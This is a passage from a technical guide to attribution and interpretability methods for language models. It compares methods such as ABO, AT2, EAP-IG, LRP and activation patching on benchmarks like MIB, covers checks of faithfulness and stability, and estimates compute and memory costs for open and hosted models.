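| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
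| Equal score for every token | 92.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Size of gradient | 89.8% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Input × Gradient | 86.4% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| AtMan | 79.8% | 86.7% | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| AT2 | 79.6% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ABO | 54.7% | 72.2% | 81.1% | 84.6% |

ABO adds an adjustable number to the raw attention scores each token receives, with the same number in every head and layer. It then searches for the numbers that make the answer most likely, with a penalty for large ones, and uses them as the tokens' scores. Across three models, the share of the score that ABO placed correctly at 1,000 tokens was 17 to 25 percentage points higher than the best existing method's. At 10,000 tokens, it was about 10 points higher.

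These figures may overstate how poorly the older methods do at long lengths. The prompt has about 72 relevant tokens at every length, but the number of irrelevant ones grows from 928 to 9,928, and even tiny scores add up over that many tokens. Based on AT2's figures, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. By this measure, AT2 separated the two groups better in the longer prompt, even though a larger share of its total score went to irrelevant tokens.

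Averages can still hide a bad ranking. Zhang and colleagues found high scores on sentence breaks and common words such as "the", which suggests that some methods score tokens highly because they attract attention rather than because they affect the answer. They tested rankings more directly by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens from long passages and having Qwen3-14B answer questions about what was left. The choice of method mattered little with half of the tokens deleted, when accuracy was 81.7 per cent with ABO, 81.2 with AT2 and 79.3 with Input × Gradient. It mattered much more with 95 per cent deleted, when the figures were 51.2, 36.2 and 9.8.

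ABO needs a separate search for every example, which adds compute and makes its scores vary between runs. It could also give a high score to a word that the model barely used, if paying more attention to that word would make the answer more likely. In one experiment, the researchers increased the attention to words that a model had overlooked in 50 mathematics problems, which corrected 45 of the answers.

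### Testing scores for latents

The most direct test for latents is to patch some of them and compare the measured effects with the scores. The sample should include random latents as well as the highest-scoring ones, to catch important latents that the method missed. The reliability score for attribution patching can help identify doubtful estimates, but it can't replace measuring the effects.

One summary figure is rarely enough. Suppose the measured effects of three heads are −2, −1 and 0.2, and the estimates are −1, −0.5 and 0.1. The correlation is perfect and the signs are right, but every estimate is half the measured effect. These estimates are good enough for choosing which head to study, but not for saying how much of the answer it explains.

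Patching one latent at a time also reveals little about how several work together, as in the earlier example of two heads that both supply the name "Mary". Researchers therefore also test whole circuits by keeping the highest-scoring parts and replacing everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardises this test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit as

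*f* = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer. In the "empty" circuit, every part has its counterfactual value. If m is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 1.5 for the circuit under test, then *f* = 4.5/6 = 0.75.

MIB calculates *f* for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f*, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line *f* = 1, so zero is best. The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, a circuit that leaves out heads working against the right answer might have an *f* of 1.3, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD because the circuit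 no longer behaves like the model.

The benchmark has four tasks: the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. For that model, the score is the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. All the other columns in this table show CMD:

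| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, names | Llama-3.1-8B, hard science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
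| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG with a five-step path between the inputs did best on average on both CPR and CMD. The version with a path between activations needs more passes because it has to repeat its steps for every layer.

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the bad results. They also note that it measures the effect of each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many connections together. Agreement with exact patching therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

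The first two rows show that EAP scored better when it used the same kind of removal as the test. On GPT-2, it had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, which the benchmark also uses, and 0.29 with averages. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't involve removing anything, the version with averages was slightly better.

Three teams submitted eight methods to a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team got the best CPR by averaging the scores of several methods, including three versions of EAP. This raised CPR on GPT-2's names task from 1.85, the figure for EAP-IG with a path between inputs, to 2.43. That team submitted results for only three combinations of model and task. Another team recalculated the scores on many resampled sets of prompts and dropped connections whose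 scores kept changing sign. Its method had a CMD of 0.08 or less on eight of nine combinations, but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where ordinary EAP scored 0.09.

### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit can pass these tests without being specific to its task. The first MLP in a model might be necessary both for naming Mary and for adding two numbers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored the model's parts on 1,000 examples per task and defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the examples.

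They measured consistency as the share of one example's parts that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they switched off a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the drops in accuracy:

| Parts | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Extra damage from own circuit, EAP-IG | Extra damage from own circuit, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
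| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but switching off another task's circuit did almost as much damage as switching off the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. An early test with learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

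Neither result proves that the scores are wrong, since a model may well reuse its MLPs for everything and use different neurons for two sentences about different people. But a list of important MLPs is little help in explaining how a model does a particular task, and a list of neurons from one prompt may not apply to the next.

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For heads and MLPs, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

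### How much the circuit changes with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the sample of prompts. They patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, which is real variation in the model's behaviour. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation added noise.

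They then drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG again on each one. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. At that index, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.80.

Settings that researchers may not think to report had larger effects. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one set of settings and a circuit of 10 with another. The Jaccard index between the two circuits was 0.09, and the highest possible for circuits of these sizes is 0.36. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 19 and 20 per cent, so that measure couldn't show which was the better explanation.

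Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and they stress that this threshold is tentative. The index counts all connections equally, so a circuit could fail this test because weak connections near the cutoff for inclusion keep changing, even if the strong ones stay the same.

### Sanity checks with random weights

A method can produce sensible-looking scores that depend little on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in 2018, using image classifiers. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a new model on randomly shuffled labels. If the scores stay much the same, they can't reflect what the original model learned. Some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image failed because they mostly traced the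 edges of objects.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Replacing the unembedding matrix with random numbers destroys a model's predictions but doesn't change its attention weights, so attention rollout would give the same scores. Ranking words by the length of their embedding vectors would also give the same scores, yet that ranking beat every gradient method for Llama 2 when Abbasi and colleagues removed words from film reviews. A good result in a removal test therefore isn't enough to show that scores are faithful.

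The test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method's scores are right, since any calculation that uses the weights will change when the weights do.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some limits apply no matter how carefully a method is run. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the SHAP family of methods, which includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

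A case with one input shows the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an input of *x* = 1 and two possible models:

| Model | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Complete score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) = *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces both scores to be 1, because both models rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. But a small increase in *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*, so the score alone can't show which way the output will move. A score of zero doesn't mean the output is insensitive to *x* either, since *x* − *x*² is 0 at both the baseline and the input but has a slope of −1 at *x* = 1. The same problem occurs in models with many inputs, because linearity makes each input's score depend only on its own function.

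The theorem generalises this example. For any complete and linear method, no rule for reading the scores can be sure of doing better than guessing how the model responds to changes near the input. It needs three assumptions:

- the input can vary continuously around its current value;
- the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question;
- the possible models include enough functions made of straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks do.

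This worst-case result shows only that misleading models exist, so a particular trained model may not be one of them. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

The scores still have several uses despite this result. In the example, a score of 1 correctly gives the change from the baseline to the input, and the mistake is to use it to predict a different change. Gradients are accurate for very small changes, and most methods work on linear models. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly which change matters and then running the model many times with that change. For a prompt, this means deleting or replacing the words in question.

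They say the proof extends to inputs with a limited number of possible values, as long as there are more than a few. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary removal scores. Completeness can still mislead with two values. In the toy model, the complete scores for x1 and x2 are 3 each, but removing either one lowers the target by 6.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs work as a group. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups, which is another reason to score "never" and "fails" together in the film review.

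### An order of checks for one attribution

These checks are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. Checks 5 and 6 apply to latents and to claims about more than one prompt.

1. Run the comparison prompt by itself. If the target hardly changes or the output is garbled, the scores have nothing meaningful to explain.
2. If the method claims completeness, add up the scores. A total that is far from the change in the target means that the calculation is too coarse or has lost part of the effect.
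3. Remove the few tokens with the highest scores, then remove the same number at random several times. The attribution fails if the random removals move the target just as much.
4. Repeat the third check with another replacement, such as a different word instead of a deletion. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the replacement.
5. For latents, patch the top few and a random sample of the others. Wrong signs at the top, or large effects among latents with low scores, mean that the ranking is unreliable.
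6. For a claim about a whole task, repeat the attribution on paraphrases and new samples of prompts, and switch off the circuit for an unrelated task as a control. The claim fails if the top parts keep changing or if the unrelated circuit does as much damage.
7. Once for each method and model, replace the trained weights with random ones. If the scores stay much the same, discard the method.

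## Comparing coverage and cost, and choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on what you want to score and how much access you have to the model, and then on compute and memory.

### The methods side by side

In this table, F stands for a forward pass and B for a backward pass. The memory column leaves out the model's weights.

| Method | What it scores | Routes followed or held fixed | Passes | Extra memory | Access needed |
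|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the prompt | Prompt parts | Follows all | *n* + 1 F for leave-one-out, 32 to 256 F for ContextCite | Little | The answer's probability, or many sampled answers |
| Attention weights | Prompt tokens | Ignores MLPs and usually values | 1 F | The attention weights | Attention weights |
| Input × Gradient | Inputs and all latents | Follows all, for small changes only | 1 F, 1 B | Every layer's activations | Gradients |
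| Integrated Gradients, *m* steps | Inputs or chosen latents | Follows all, along a path | *m* F, *m* B | Every layer's activations | Gradients |
| LRP and LTP | Inputs and all latents | Holds normalization divisors fixed (CP-LRP also fixes attention weights) | 1 F, 1 B | Every layer's activations | Gradients and the model's code |
| DePass | Tokens or chosen latents | Holds attention weights and divisors fixed | Grows with the number of parts | One vector per part at each position | Activations |
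| DeltaTrace | Prompt tokens | Follows all, splits products by a convention | 2 F, 1 B | Reduced by recomputing each layer | Activations and the model's code |
| Activation patching | Chosen latents | Follows all later routes | 2 F, plus 1 F per latent | Little | Control over activations |
| Attribution patching | All latents | Follows all, for small changes only | 2 F, 1 B | Activations from both runs | Gradients |
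| Attribution graphs | Features and the links between them | Holds attention weights and divisors fixed | 1 F, about 1 B per active feature | Activations and a transcoder | Gradients and a trained transcoder |

No method in the table measures exact effects for every latent in a fixed number of passes.

### A budget for one prompt

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one forward pass takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, at 2*N* FLOPs per token for *N* parameters. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, computing a gradient takes the equivalent of three forward passes, or 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses the same figure.

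The last column assumes 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, the rate implied by Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for training dictionaries on one H100 GPU. Real software is often slower.

| Job | Forward passes, or equivalent | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient or LRP | 3 | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 0.1 seconds |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 0.13 seconds |
| AtP\*, with both corrections | about 40 to 70 | 0.6 to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 to 2 seconds |
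| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 60 | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds |
| Leave-one-out for every token | about 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 32 seconds |
| Patching 1,024 heads, all positions together | about 1,024 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 33 seconds |
| Patching each head at each position | about 1 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours |
| Patching each neuron at each position | about 459 million | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 170 days |

Patching every neuron on this one prompt would take slightly more compute than training the dictionary of 5 million features for the larger Gemma 2 model.

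The ranking stays the same under both a lower and a higher estimate of how long a backward pass takes. If the software skips weight gradients and a backward pass takes only as long as a forward pass, the first two rows fall to 2 and 3, and Integrated Gradients falls to 40. *Prospector Heads* (2024) allows for backward passes that take up to three times as long as forward passes, which would give 4, 5 and 80.

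Reusing stored values can shorten the patching jobs. Replacing a head's output at one position changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier positions, so the program only has to recompute the rest. On average, that is about half the layers and half the positions, which should cut the nine hours to a little over two.

Attention methods add almost no computation once the model has run. According to *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, the scoring step takes 78 million multiplications and additions for a 2,000-token answer and 50 image regions. A forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model on the same answer takes more than 100,000 times as much arithmetic.

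Measured running times also depend heavily on text length. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues' one-pass method was three times as fast as activation patching on short factual prompts and 42 times as fast on longer passages.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

A backward pass through a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 needs 5.2 gigabytes of memory to store activations for 1,000 tokens, assuming 20 stored vectors per token in each layer. The weights take another 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

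Gradient checkpointing reduces the first figure. In a 64-layer model, for example, the software can save the input to every eighth layer. When the backward pass reaches a block of eight layers, the software recomputes the block's activations from its saved input, uses them and discards them. It holds at most 8 saved inputs and 8 layers of activations at once. Memory grows with the square root of the number of layers if the block size does too. The extra forward pass raises the compute for Input × Gradient or LRP from 3 to 4 in the budget.

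A transformer layer's input is one vector per token, while its activations take about 20, so it makes sense to save only the input to every layer and hold the activations of one layer at a time. For the 32-layer model, that means holding 32 inputs and 20 activation vectors per token, 52 in total instead of 640, which takes about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 5.2. The neuron scores can then take more memory than these vectors, since 459 million scores at two bytes each occupy 0.9 gigabytes.

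For models of this size, the weights usually take up most of the memory. On the longer passages, Jantsch and colleagues' method used only 12 per cent more peak memory than activation patching, but they list stored activations as a limitation for very large models and very long texts.

### AttnLRP's cost measurements

Achtibat and colleagues compare AttnLRP with removal methods that need one forward pass per token, such as AtMan. Their table gives growth rates relative to a single forward pass:

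| Method | Compute | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with checkpointing | constant | square root of the number of layers |
| One removal per token | proportional to the number of tokens | constant |

The accompanying text, however, describes the memory growth as logarithmic. Square-root growth is consistent with the stated two forward passes and one backward pass, because logarithmic growth would require recomputing some layers several times. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP software LXT, also gives the square root. The difference is small at current depths. For 64 layers, the square root is 8 and the base-2 logarithm is 6.

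Achtibat and colleagues also write that perturbing latents increases the amount of computation exponentially. Testing latents one at a time increases it only linearly, so 1,024 heads take 1,024 runs. The growth would be exponential for testing every combination of heads, which would take 2¹⁰²⁴ runs.

The cost tests measured running time and peak memory for single attributions on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using prompts of 32 to 4,096 tokens. They ran on a computer with four 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs. The energy prices were calculated by assuming 130 watts per GPU and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour on all four GPUs therefore costs about 8 cents, and the energy prices are essentially running times converted to money.

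On the 70-billion-parameter model, AttnLRP ran out of the available 160 gigabytes of memory before reaching the full 4,096 tokens, even with checkpointing. Removing one token at a time worked at that length, but it takes 4,096 forward passes. Gradient-weighted rollout needed similar resources to AttnLRP.

Two features of the test made this limit tighter than necessary. The weights took 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which left only 20 gigabytes for everything else. The test also ran without FlashAttention, because the methods it compared read the full attention matrices.

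### Models behind an interface

Many commercial models accept text and return text, and nobody outside the company can score their latents. Outsiders can still score the prompt, but the number of calls they need depends on whether the interface returns log-probabilities. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude return none, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the few most likely tokens. Providers can change this, so the current documentation is worth checking.

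If an interface returns log-probabilities, a removal method needs one call for each forward pass. Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred calls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares methods in this setting on commercial interfaces, giving each method the same number of calls. A multi-armed bandit strategy spends a limited number of trials mainly on the options that have looked best so far.

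Some interfaces return log-probabilities only for words the model has just written. If you delete a sentence from the prompt, the model may write a different answer, and you then can't get a score for the original answer. Rephrasing the question so that the answer is a single word, such as "yes" or "no", often avoids this problem.

Without log-probabilities, the direct approach is to sample the answer repeatedly and count how often it makes the claim you want to explain. If 60 of 100 answers make the claim with the full prompt and 40 of 100 make it with a certain paragraph removed, that paragraph's score is 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 7 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 34. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Asking only for the most likely answer saves calls, but then a paragraph gets no score unless removing it changes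 that answer.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute instead. One network learns from a model's past prompts and responses which sentences go together, then guides the training of a second, smaller network that scores prompt sentences. Scoring an answer then takes no calls to the original model. Because the scores rest on patterns in past responses, they could miss an unusual reason behind a single answer.

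Open weights remove most of these limits, though the software may have its own restrictions. The LXT documentation describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use, so a company should check the terms before using it.

### Quantized weights

Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. The rounding changes the activations, which may change the attribution scores.

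Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the original and rounded versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens and read both with the same sparse autoencoder. A feature survived if its activations in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall is an improvement:

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
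|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original even though almost a fifth of its features had changed. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that findings about features carry over to the rounded model. At 6 bits the damage was partial, and every feature kept a correlation of at least 0.5. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods such as GPTQ and AWQ may preserve more.

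Quantization can also change how many neurons attribution identifies as important. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), attribution on a set of yes-or-no questions identified more neurons as important in the quantized versions of Phi-2 and Qwen-3B than in the originals, but fewer in the quantized versions of Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B.

Achtibat and colleagues leave open how quantization affects AttnLRP's scores, and their Mixtral results come from a model with 4-bit weights. Scores from a quantized model can still explain that model well, but they may not apply to a version with different precision, so it is safest to run the attribution on the version people use.

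### Screening first and confirming afterwards

A fast method can find the parts that look important, and an exact one can then measure them. The earlier 1,000-token prompt has about a million combinations of head and position, so patching them all would take about a million forward passes. Attribution patching ranks them all in the equivalent of 4 forward passes. Patching the top 200 and another 200 chosen at random brings the total to about 400.

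The random sample gives only weak protection against missed heads. If none of the 200 has a large effect, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the rest do, but out of a million that could still be nearly 15,000. The check by Kramár and colleagues patches many latents together, so it covers far more of them per pass, provided their effects are roughly additive. In their tests, AtP\* ranked only a small minority of the important latents too low.

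Exact patching also can't correct an error that both methods share, such as a near-zero score for each of two redundant heads. Patching the shortlisted heads together, or restoring them one at a time in the counterfactual run, can reveal the redundancy.

### Auditing one answer through an interface

Suppose a hosted model tells a customer that a warranty covers water damage, and the prompt contained 20 paragraphs of policy. Removal is the natural choice, and the target is whether the answer says water damage is covered. If the interface gives log-probabilities, you can ask for a yes or no and delete one paragraph at a time, which takes 21 calls, including one with the full prompt. You can then repeat the process with the sentences of the two highest-scoring paragraphs.

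If the interface returns only text, you can start with 20 samples for the full prompt and for each of the 20 deletions, or 420 calls. The standard error of each score can be as high as 16 points, so this finds only large effects. You can then take 200 new samples for the full prompt, for each of the top three deletions and for all three deletions together. These 1,000 calls reduce the standard error to 5 points or less. Taking 200 samples for each of the 21 prompts from the start would require 4,200 calls.

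If no paragraph stands out, delete random halves of the paragraphs to check whether the policy repeats the rule.

### Finding the heads behind a behaviour

With open weights and short prompts, exact patching of every head is often practical. Testing 1,024 heads on 100 pairs of 20-token prompts takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. At the rate used above, that is roughly a minute if the software processes many prompts together. Kramár and colleagues also see no benefit from their fast methods for large components, such as whole layers, on short prompts. Even with 1,000-token prompts, patching each head at all positions together takes about an hour for 100 pairs.

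Attribution patching becomes worthwhile when the position matters too. Patching each head at each position would take 38 days for those 100 long pairs, while attribution patching estimates all of these effects in 13 seconds. Measuring the top 50 head-position combinations and 200 random ones exactly on every pair adds about 13 minutes. For neurons, an estimate is the only realistic first step. If the estimates for MLPs look unreliable, RelP is worth trying instead.

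### Scoring thousands of documents

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has answered 10,000 questions, each from its own document of 100 sentences. We want to know which sentences each answer relied on. At 20 tokens per sentence, the cost formulas in Liu and colleagues and the pass counts above give these totals:

| Method | H100 hours |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out in the 70-billion-parameter model | 154 |
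| Screening with an 8-billion-parameter model, then rescoring the top ten sentences | 19 |
| Input × Gradient or LRP in the 70-billion-parameter model | 4.7 |
| Screening with a 1-billion-parameter model, then rescoring the top ten sentences | 3.6 |
| AT2, not counting its training | 1.6 |

AT2 is a good choice if the same model will answer many more questions. For a single batch, screening with a small model from the same family is simpler, and the final scores measure the effects of actual deletions in the large model.

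Liu and colleagues found that their combined shortcuts could score an answer 30 times as fast as the model generated it. On HotpotQA, where people had marked the relevant sentences, a 300-fold speed-up lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 10 per cent.

Running full leave-one-out on 200 randomly chosen documents adds about three hours, whichever main method is used. Comparing the results with the faster scores shows how often those scores miss a sentence that mattered.
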